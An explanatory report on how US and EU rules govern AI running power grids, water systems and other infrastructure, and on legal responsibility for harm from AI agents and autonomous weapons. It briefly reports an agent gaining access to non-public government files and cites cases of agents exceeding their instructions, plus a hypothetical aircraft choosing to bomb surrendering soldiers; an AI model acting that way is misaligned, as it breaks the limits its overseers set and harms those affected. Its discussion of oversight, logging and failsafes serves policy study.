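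A more basic problem with judging by results is that they come late. If the model had misread the crowd but the drone had landed somewhere else, no one would have been injured and the mistake might not have appeared in the company's report. The FAA might learn of the flaw only after the same software was on thousands of drones. But a performance-based rule can measure performance before anyone gets hurt. The FAA could accept an industry standard only if it included a test of landing-site selection, with crowds sitting, standing, under umbrellas and in the dark, and set a maximum share of them that the drone may mistake for empty ground. Manufacturers could still choose how to pass the test.

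## Rules for AI in power, water and other infrastructure

No American or EU rule that applied in December 2026 set a specific standard for how well an AI must run a power grid or waterworks. Utilities have binding duties about their software, but most concern cybersecurity, such as who may log in and which programs a control room may run. These duties can keep an intruder away from a circuit breaker, but they do much less to stop an AI with permission to operate breakers from opening the wrong one. Nearly all the official documents that discuss AI decisions in any detail are voluntary.

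### The joint guidance of December 2025

The fullest official advice is the guidance that CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published on 3 December 2025. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how developers build it securely, and train staff accordingly.
2. Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, and what it would mean for data, suppliers and existing equipment.
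3. Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing before the AI touches live equipment.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes.

The second principle is probably the most useful, because it requires a utility to check whether an established technology would do the job before buying AI. In the guidance's example, an imaginary company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company decides beforehand that success would mean 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. If an ordinary vibration alarm could achieve the same, the company wouldn't need the AI.

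The agencies advise utilities to limit closed-loop control, in which AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, but don't rule it out. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They say a utility should put an AI's recommendations through its existing process for approving changes. If the AI directly updates the logic that controls equipment, safety thresholds or readings from other sensors should bring a person in.

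The agencies advise keeping conventional automation or manual control ready as a failsafe. They also want logs to record an AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines, which would help investigators reconstruct what it did.

The firmest warning is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means protecting people and property from physical harm. Choosing which power line to take out of service for repair might not count as a safety decision in that sense, although a bad choice could black out a hospital. The phrase "such as" also leaves unclear how far the warning covers the small predictive models that already run some equipment.

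None of this is compulsory. The document states that it imposes no requirements and that anyone who follows it does so voluntarily.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is preparing a second voluntary document. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note of 7 April (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), proposes a "profile" that would apply NIST's general AI framework to critical infrastructure. The profile would help operators choose risk-management practices and tell suppliers what they need. The examples include robots with predictable fail-safe controllers, and optimisation software that copes gradually with bad conditions while alerting its supervisors. NIST's *Concept Note* page invites companies to join a group that will comment on the work. NIST does not appear to have published a draft by early December.

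NIST is also revising its main guide to OT security, the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 November. The announcement lists new material on water systems, freight rail and network security, but nothing on AI.

### The case for more closed-loop AI

Some uses of AI lose much of their value if a person has to approve every action. The French wastewater plants saved electricity by letting AI run the blowers. If someone had to approve a new plan every few minutes, they might soon approve plans without checking them. Approval can also come too late, as it would have in Spain's blackout.

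Speed is also an argument for using AI to defend against cyberattacks. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, warns that attackers are using AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up. It calls for the US government to support AI-enabled defences in OT. The coalition isn't asking for AI to run pumps, but Sheh and Stanley's examples include agents that respond to cyber incidents autonomously. Such an agent could still do physical harm. If it wrongly identified a pump's controller as compromised and disconnected it, the pump might stop.

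The argument for caution is that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it against the risks, according to *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026). The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), which co-wrote the joint guidance, advises using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the right answer depends on the equipment. Aeration is slow, staff can correct most mistakes, and local controllers can enforce limits, so requiring approval for every setting would lose the savings and add little safety. On the grid, speed alone is a weaker argument for AI, because a fixed rule can often act just as fast and is much easier to check.

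### Mandatory standards for the American grid

The US power grid has far stricter rules than most infrastructure. After the 2003 blackout, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which made reliability standards mandatory. NERC writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Penalties for breaking one can exceed $1 million a day. The standards cover the "bulk electric system", broadly the high-voltage network and the larger power stations. State regulators oversee most local distribution.

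The standards on cybersecurity are called Critical Infrastructure Protection, or CIP. Four of them matter most for AI:

| Standard | What it requires | How it could affect an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Rate each computer system's possible impact on the grid as high, medium or low | An agent that can control many power stations may need a higher rating |
| CIP-004 | Authorise people's access, review it and withdraw it when they no longer need it | Someone has to decide whose access the agent uses |
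| CIP-007 | Install security patches and log security events | The log may show when the agent connected |
| CIP-010 | Record each system's configuration and authorise changes to it | Installing a new version of the agent may need approval |

These requirements vary with the impact rating, and many of them do not apply to low-impact systems. None of the four covers whether the agent makes good decisions.

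Other NERC standards do concern decisions. Certified operators must staff the control desks, keep the grid within its limits, and assess its condition at least every 30 minutes. At FirstEnergy in 2003, nobody knew that the alarm program had stopped. Another standard now addresses that failure by requiring transmission companies to have a separate monitor that alerts operators when their alarm program fails.

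These rules apply whether or not a company uses AI, but they were written with conventional software in mind. The monitor would not detect a problem if an AI kept running but gave operators a misleading summary of the alarms.

### What FERC's auditors found

FERC's staff audit several companies each year for compliance with the CIP standards and publish the general lessons without naming the companies. One of the three lessons in the report of 13 October 2026 is about AI. The report calls ordinary AI tools "super intelligence", a term that a presidential order introduced on 29 September. NIST is also adopting the term in its own publications.

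*FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on the CIP standards, summarises the AI lesson from FERC's audits. The auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks covered by the standards. Companies generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled access. FERC's examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the finding is mostly about office assistants rather than programs that switch breakers. It relates to the parts of CIP-004 on access to grid systems and to sensitive information about them. For example, an engineer who pastes a substation's network diagram into a chatbot could break those rules even if the chatbot gives no advice.

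The report doesn't create a new standard, and the companies must still follow the CIP standards. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), the previous edition, states that such staff reports don't bind the Commission.

Another of the 2026 lessons may matter more for AI, although FERC's staff didn't link it to AI. In two cases, a parent company or contractor controlled power stations for several registered operators from a single control centre. Each operator had rated its own systems as low-impact, but together the stations met the criteria for medium impact. The usual threshold for such a centre is 1,500 megawatts, so four operators with 500 megawatts each could all rate their systems low-impact while one centre controlled 2,000 megawatts.

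An AI supplier could end up in the same position if four companies gave its agent control of their stations. One flaw in the agent could then affect all 2,000 megawatts, but each company would assess only its own stations. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* suggests that utilities should reconsider an AI tool's impact rating whenever an update expands what the tool can monitor or control across sites.

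### When the supplier changes the model

CIP-010 requires companies to keep a baseline for each medium- or high-impact system. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, the installed software, the open network ports and the security patches. A company must authorise any change that departs from it.

Suppose a control room uses a program that recommends when to take lines out of service for repairs. The program relies on a language model in the supplier's data centre, and the supplier replaces that model. The control room's computers still have the same operating system, software version, ports and patches, so the baseline hasn't changed and nobody has to approve anything. But the new model may recommend repairs on hot afternoons when the old one would have postponed them. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes this gap and adds that a supplier can also switch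 on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years earlier.

A model stored on the company's own computers would be easier to control, because installing a new version would probably change the baseline. But CIP-010 mainly requires the company to check that the change hasn't weakened its security controls, so a new model could pass that check and still give worse advice.

Ampyx Cyber proposes that certain AI changes should lead a company to review its approval again, including a new model version, wider permissions, a new data connection and the removal of a human approval step. The joint guidance would help by having utilities negotiate contracts that require suppliers to explain their AI features and let the utility decide when to switch them off. But these contracts only help if the supplier knows that a change matters and reports it.

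A utility could also test for changes itself. It could keep 200 past repair requests with known good answers and run them through the program every night. If an update changed 3% of the program's answers, the test would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one changed answer (1 − 0.97²⁰⁰). If the update changed only one answer in 1,000, the chance would be about 18%. The test would catch broad changes but miss most rare ones. The utility would also have to measure beforehand how much the program's answers vary without an update.

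### New York's inventory

State regulators oversee much of what the federal standards leave out, and New York has started by asking utilities what AI they have. Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* describes the order that the state's Public Service Commission issued on 17 September 2026 in Case 26-M-0552. The order gave 12 electricity, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, until 16 November to make two filings, unless the Commission's secretary granted an extension.

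One filing must list every use of AI in the utility's operations and describe each system, its purpose and "the level of human oversight". The other must disclose the utility's AI policies, including how it tests systems before use and verifies their output, and how staff can override them. The Commission will compare these practices with each utility's legal duty to provide safe and reliable service.

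*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service as utilities' common uses of AI. New York regulators believe that using more AI to manage utilities creates new risks for infrastructure, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026).

The order is binding, but it requires disclosure and doesn't set a standard for the AI. A staff member who presented it called the inventory "step zero". The order's questions about testing and overrides still address the quality of decisions more directly than the CIP standards do.

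The inventory's main weakness is that it can quickly go out of date. The Commission's chair said that utilities would report twice a year, but the order requires only the two November filings. Ampyx Cyber points out that OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice that one of its agents had gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website in June 2026. A utility using a supplier's agent will usually know less than the developer about what the agent is doing.

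Arizona is at an earlier stage. In March 2026, a commissioner opened an inquiry into how utilities use AI, including to run plants and respond to storms, and scheduled a workshop for October. The inquiry includes requests for information from utilities but has not produced any rules.

### Water and nuclear power

American water utilities have no equivalent of the CIP standards. Federal law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to automated systems, and to prepare an emergency plan, but it doesn't prescribe particular security controls. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction months later after several states and water associations sued. Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* calls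 water the clearest example of thin regulation and reports that Congress is considering two bills with opposite approaches.

CISA can't fill this gap by issuing orders, because its binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies. Even there, it can't enforce them. Auditors found that 78 of 102 agencies hadn't fully carried out one directive almost eight months after the deadline.

Water law is stricter about the quality of tap water. Drinking water must meet federal limits whether a person or an AI runs the pumps, so an AI's mistake can put a utility in breach. But some limits are averaged over such a long period that a short accident may not breach them. The federal limit for chlorine is 4 milligrams per litre as an annual average. If an AI raised the level from 1 to 20 for a single day, the annual average of daily readings would rise only to about 1.05. The utility would probably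 have to warn its customers, but it wouldn't have broken the annual limit.

Nuclear power has some of the strictest rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each American reactor, and its long-standing rules let only licensed operators handle the controls. Anyone who operates other equipment that could affect the reactor's power needs a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. The owner must also get the Commission's approval before making certain changes to the plant, such as one that could make safety equipment fail in a way that the original safety analysis didn't consider. An owner who wanted to put a neural network in a reactor's protection system would very probably have to examine whether it could cause such a failure.

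Before a change is made, these rules require evidence that the plant will behave safely, although they don't mention neural networks. Some details may change, because a presidential order of May 2025 told the Commission to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. The process is slow and expensive, so it would make little sense to impose it on every small waterworks. A lighter version, requiring a regulator's approval only for AI that could change chemical doses or shut off a town's supply, would be more proportionate.

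### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will come closest to a general law on the quality of an AI's decisions. The systems it classes as "high-risk" include safety components for managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the Act is a system that monitors water pressure. Programs used only for cybersecurity do not count as safety components.

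The developer must then manage the system's risks throughout its life by identifying and reducing foreseeable dangers, including those from misuse, and testing the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The Act doesn't say what the thresholds should be, so a developer could choose 99% or 99.99% accuracy for a valve controller, as long as it could defend the choice.

The design must also let people oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, noticing when it goes wrong, ignoring or reversing its output, and stopping it safely. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The utility must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so closed-loop control remains legal. These rules also can't give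 overseers more time, which the Patriot crews lacked.

The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Drones and most other aviation products come under aviation law instead, although the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules. Both laws can apply to the same job. A drone that inspects power lines flies under aviation law, but software that analyses its pictures and cuts the power to a dangerous line could be a safety component of the grid under the Act.

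The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, before many of the technical standards were ready. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that already have their own EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

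| AI system | Likely status | Start of high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Software that shuts off part of a town's gas network when it detects a dangerous pressure | High-risk, as a safety component of infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety software built into a pressure vessel that needs outside certification | High-risk, as part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that saves electricity at a wastewater plant | Probably not high-risk | None |
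| Targeting software for a military drone | Excluded | None |

The wastewater software probably falls outside the list, which covers water supply but doesn't mention sewage, and the software's main purpose is to save energy. An error in the software could still pollute a river, so the French plants' discharge limits may protect the public better than the Act will.

If a private utility installs a high-risk system before December 2027, the new duties will apply only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't clear whether retraining a model on another year's data would count as a significant change. If it doesn't, a utility could run the system for many years without meeting the new duties.

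### What NIS2 requires in the meantime

Until then, the main EU-wide law for AI in a utility's systems is NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in energy, transport, drinking water, wastewater and other sectors. EU countries had to write it into national law by October 2024, but many missed the deadline.

NIS2 requires these organisations to manage the risks to their networks and computer systems. Their measures must cover access control, backups, staff training, suppliers' security and the secure purchase and maintenance of software. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be held liable for breaches. The maximum fine for the most important organisations is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

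Some of this also incidentally helps with flawed AI reasoning. A utility that plans for losing its control software will be better prepared to switch off an AI that misbehaves, and one that examines its suppliers may learn how they update their models. NIS2 also covers system failures and human error, not just deliberate attacks. But its purpose is to keep systems secure and available, and it doesn't require a utility to measure how often its AI makes bad recommendations, such as closing the wrong valve.

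### A correctly logged-in agent opens the wrong breaker

Suppose an AI agent at a transmission company has an approved account and permission to switch equipment at 12 substations. An engineer asks it to disconnect the Mill Road line for repairs. The agent opens the breaker for the Mill Lane line instead and cuts power to 8,000 homes for an hour. Nobody has broken in, the software is the approved version, and the log records every command correctly.

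| Rules | Did the company break them? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | It ignored the advice if nobody approved the switching | The guidance is voluntary |
| NERC's CIP standards | Probably not | The account, software and log were all in order |
| NERC's operating standards | Only if the grid exceeded its limits or staff failed in a required task | Losing 8,000 homes isn't necessarily a breach |
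| New York's order | Not if the company had listed the agent | The order requires disclosure, though the duty to provide safe and reliable service still applies |
| NIS2 | Probably not | The security measures worked, though the company may have to report the outage |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Possibly | It depends on the agent's purpose and on how the developer and the company managed the risk |

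The AI Act is the only one of these that would directly cover how the agent confused the two names, but it might not apply, because a program that arranges routine repairs is not obviously a safety component. But the Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people, and opening the wrong breaker could endanger a patient on a ventilator in one of the 8,000 homes. If the Act did apply, a single mistake wouldn't prove a breach. Investigators would ask whether the developer had tested the agent on similar names, and whether anyone at the company could have stopped it.

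The repair crew at Mill Road may be in more danger than the 8,000 households, because they expect a dead line and the line is still live. But they are better protected, by an old rule that has nothing to do with AI. American workplace safety law requires crews to test that a high-voltage line is dead, and normally to earth it, before treating it as safe to touch. This protects them whether the mistake was made by the agent or a tired operator.

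A regulator could apply the same idea to the breaker by requiring a simple program, separate from the agent, to compare each switching command with the written repair permit and block the command if the two name different lines. The rule would not need to define AI, and it would still work after the supplier changed the model. The check would not help if the engineer had written "Mill Lane" on the permit by mistake, so the crew would still have to test the line.

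## Who answers for the damage

Suppose the agent that opened the wrong breaker on Mill Lane had cut off a ventilator and killed a patient. Its command caused the death, much as a falling branch might have. The company may be legally liable and have to compensate the family, even if none of its staff did anything wrong. Moral responsibility falls only on people who deserve blame, such as a manager who ignored earlier near misses. A duty to report does not depend on whether anyone was at fault.

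### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. People deserve blame for harm only if they intended it, or could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. Nobody intended this harm.
3. The machine learned its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator could foresee what it would do.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense.
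5. Therefore no one is to blame.

Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer can argue that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle learned the error on Mars. The example fits a drone's vision model less well if the model stops learning before deployment, because testers can examine the same model that will fly.

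*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), a philosophy paper, applied the argument to weapons. In its example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose badly, and the commander didn't control its choice. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow argues that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

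But Sparrow makes two exceptions. Programmers are to blame if they were negligent. If a weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer who fires it is to blame, as with long-range artillery, because the officer accepts the risk that it will hit the wrong place. Most current drones seem closer to the second case.

The third premise is the weakest, because blame normally requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not its details. A commander who knows that a drone mistakes 2% of vans for ammunition trucks can expect it to attack about four of the 200 vans on a busy road, though nobody can foresee which four.

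### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people can be to blame for what they did before the machine acted. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable. A responsible director would therefore approve an agent only if its authority was limited and could be revoked. On this view, someone is to blame for much of the harm that no one would otherwise answer for, but not for harm caused by a flaw that careful testing would have missed.

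For weapons, *The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that the commander keeps control by choosing whether to activate the weapon. That choice shows control, but it doesn't show that the commander knew the risks, because the manufacturer may have misled them about the weapon's error rate.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance. This would give a victim's family someone to hold to account and would be fairer than picking an officer afterwards, but it wouldn't make the volunteer guilty of a crime.

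Strict liability makes someone pay for damage regardless of fault. It suits civil accidents, where victims mostly need money. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, warn against relying on legal changes alone. Blame gives people a reason to be careful, and victims want an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also note that bureaucracies created similar gaps in responsibility long before AI, because so many people contribute to each decision.

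Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. A flight coordinator watching 20 drones could easily become one.

### State responsibility and war crimes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and under Additional Protocol I it may have to pay compensation if they break the law of war. This does not require proof that a particular soldier was guilty. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI raises no unique problem here, because a commander still authorises the weapon's use.

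Pacholska imagines a base with an automatic gun that detects armed people who approach and ignore warnings. Villagers fleeing an attack head towards the base, carrying machetes for protection, and don't respond to the warning lights and sirens. In one version, sentries wrongly confirm that the group is hostile and the commander approves the shooting. In the other, the gun fires by itself.

The state's forces have attacked civilians in both versions, but lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule of distinction. Some say the rule concerns only what happened. Others say directing an attack at civilians implies some intent, and Pacholska finds modest support for this view, including a 2005 decision by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. If this second view is right, the state might owe the villagers nothing under that rule, whether a person or a machine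 made the mistake. The villagers may have a better claim under the duty of precaution, especially in the second version, where nobody checked who they were.

States also sometimes pay without admitting that they broke the law, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on flight 655.

Convicting an individual is much harder. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that this excludes recklessness, which means seeing a risk and accepting it. Other courts have convicted people of reckless attacks on civilians under the "wilful" standard in Additional Protocol I.

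| What the commander knew at the base | Rome Statute | Courts that accept recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerely believed the villagers were fighters | No crime | Probably no crime |
| Knew villagers might be coming and left the gun on automatic | Probably no crime | Possibly a crime |
| Knew the group were villagers and let the gun fire | War crime | War crime |

Even under the lower standard, few people may be liable. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises research by the lawyer Marta Bo, reports that most cases involving people who work with these weapons would not meet that standard, partly because the technology changes what users know about the risks.

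The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. But according to Rethinking SLIC, a website on liability for international crimes, the doctrine requires an underlying crime, and a machine without intent may not have committed one. The commander's own decision to use the weapon is therefore a better basis for a charge.

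A commander might also be liable for not stopping an attack. In an example from Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, a weapon set to attack tanks instead attacks a bus full of civilians. An operator who watched this happen and had a working stop button would be an obvious suspect. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), liability depends largely on whether the legal system treats failing to act as equivalent to acting. Treating them as equivalent is easier under Additional Protocol I, which defines the crime by the resulting death or injury, than under the Rome Statute, which defines it by the conduct.

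The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that soldiers' honest mistakes already go unpunished, so autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen this accountability gap. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative* (Bo, 2025) objects that the gaps left by human and machine mistakes can't be neatly compared, because people and machines increasingly contribute to the same mistake. Heller is right that the gap isn't new, but flaws shared by many drones could widen it.

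Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia. A prosecutor might not need to answer that, because intentionally attacking a civilian object is a separate war crime. It might be enough to prove that the operators chose a petrol station they knew to be civilian.

### Negligence and product liability

In civil cases, a victim can usually claim for negligence by showing that someone owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused them harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that the foreseeability requirement makes negligence hard to apply to people who use AI agents, but that applying it should get easier as the agents' dangers become better known.

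American courts sometimes use the Hand formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose a program that checks valve commands against repair permits costs €5,000 a year, and without it there is a 1 in 400 chance each year of an €8 million flood. The expected loss is €20,000 a year, so a company without the program looks negligent. Estimating the probability is usually the hard part. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI's own risk assessments could supply it. If the AI had logged a 5% chance that it had the wrong valve, and the company had let it act anyway, the claimant's lawyer would show the log to the court.

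Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so the victim needn't prove that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) describes the main changes. Manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale while the product is still under their control, for example because they failed to supply a safety update. Courts can order them to disclose evidence. If a case is still excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

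A mistake doesn't automatically prove a defect, since the test is whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The directive lets most countries keep a "development risk" defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. This defence is close to a legal version of the responsibility-gap argument. Germany's draft law keeps it and Finland's doesn't, so victims of the same undiscoverable flaw could get compensation from the manufacturer in Finland but not in Germany.

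The directive applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026, a date moved by one day in a correction, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). All 27 EU countries had until 9 December to write it into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. If a country is late, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

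A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, was proposed by the European Commission in 2022 to help victims who have to prove fault. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's own law.

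### Which failures must be reported

| Failure | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drone under Part 107 seriously injures someone or does over $500 of damage to other property | Remote pilot | FAA | 10 days |
| US civil drone kills or seriously injures someone | Operator | NTSB | Immediately |
| High-risk AI in the EU causes a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment | Developer | National authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
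| High-risk AI in the EU seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | Developer | National authority | 2 days |
| Cyberattack compromises or disrupts important US grid systems | Utility | CISA and the power industry's information-sharing centre | 1 hour |

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so for infrastructure systems it should take effect with the other high-risk duties on 2 December 2027. The two-day reporting deadline might not cover many blackouts, because a disruption must be irreversible to qualify.

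American rules on reporting cyber incidents may not cover an AI's mistake. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), will require many infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under White House review in November, and that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report to CISA. The law defines an incident as something that jeopardises a computer system or its information "without lawful authority". An agent that uses its own account to open the wrong breaker probably has that authority. On its new form, CISA asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat, none of which describes the agent.

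Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) cites a government count of 19 federal cybersecurity regulations for energy, only two of which require incident reports. One is the grid rule in the table. Companies made 16 reports under it in its first four years, and none met its definition of a reportable incident. The other is the Department of Energy's Form OE-417, which also covers large power cuts with no attacker. But its customer threshold is more than 50,000 customers without power for an hour, and the Mill Lane power cut affected only 8,000.

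A rule based on the damage, whatever its cause, would avoid this gap. It would still miss errors that do no harm, so regulators would also need companies to report near misses.

### The logs an investigator needs

To reconstruct an AI's decision, an investigator would need at least:

- the sensor readings, images and messages the AI received, with accurate times
- the exact versions of the model, its instructions and its settings, including any random seed
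- its output, including confidence scores and any alternatives it considered
- the commands it sent, and what the equipment and the runtime monitor did next
- what any human reviewer saw, what they decided and how long they took
- the permissions the AI had at that moment

The AI's written explanation of a decision is worth keeping but isn't enough. The supplier also has to keep old versions of the model, so that investigators can rerun the decision with altered inputs. The AI mustn't be able to edit its own logs.

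A utility can easily store an agent's logs. An agent that makes one decision a minute and logs 50 kilobytes each time produces about 26 gigabytes a year. Video from a fleet of drones takes far more space, so a company might keep only the minutes around an unusual event. Companies will have to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months under the AI Act, so they could have deleted them by the time a lawsuit starts a year later.

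Responsibility is harder to establish for military drones, because a drone usually destroys its own records when it explodes. An army could at least keep the software version, the mission limits and the test results on the ground, and these records would show what the commander knew before launch.

### A wrong valve command floods a district

Suppose a water company in an EU country that has adopted the new directive installs an AI agent in January 2028. One night a crew isolates a burst main. To restore pressure nearby, the agent opens a valve and sends water into the broken pipe for 40 minutes. The flood does €6 million of damage to homes and €2 million to shops.

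Investigators find in the logs that the integrator, the engineering firm that connected the agent to the valves, swapped two valve labels. They rerun the decision 20 times with each version of the model. The old version detects that the label doesn't match the flow readings and requests confirmation in 19 runs. The new version, which the supplier released in December and the integrator installed without testing, requests confirmation in 4. With the correct labels, neither version opens the valve.

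| Party | What went wrong | Likely basis for a claim | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the water company) | It had no program to check commands against repair permits | Negligence, or strict liability for its pipes | It relied on specialists |
| Integrator | It swapped the labels and didn't test the update | Product liability for the whole system, and negligence | The old model would have caught the mistake |
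| Model supplier | Its update made the model less cautious | Product liability for a defective component | It had told customers to check physical commands separately |

The residents would probably start with the water company. In some countries, including Germany, the owner of a water main is generally liable for damage from escaping water even if the owner wasn't at fault. The residents therefore might not have to mention AI. They could also claim against the integrator and the supplier under the directive, and if both were liable, either might have to pay the full €6 million. The shops couldn't use the directive, because it doesn't cover property that people use only for business.

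The company's insurer would first check whether the policy covers the flood. A cyber policy may cover only attacks, and a general policy may exclude software errors, so a mistake by an authorised AI could be covered by neither. Reed Smith advises companies to review their product liability, cyber and technology policies against the new directive.

If the insurer pays the whole €8 million, it can try to recover part of that from the others. Suppose a court puts half the blame on the water company, 30% on the integrator and 20% on the supplier. The integrator would owe €2.4 million and the supplier €1.6 million. But if the supplier's contract with the water company caps its liability at €200,000, the insurer would bear €5.4 million instead of €4 million. The cap wouldn't bind the residents, because the directive doesn't let manufacturers limit their liability to victims by contract.

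The dates also determine which rules apply. If the company had installed the system in 2025, the old product liability rules would normally apply, and it was never settled whether they covered standalone software. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new directive. The supplier would then have good reason to call its December release a minor update, and the investigators' reruns would be the best evidence against that claim.
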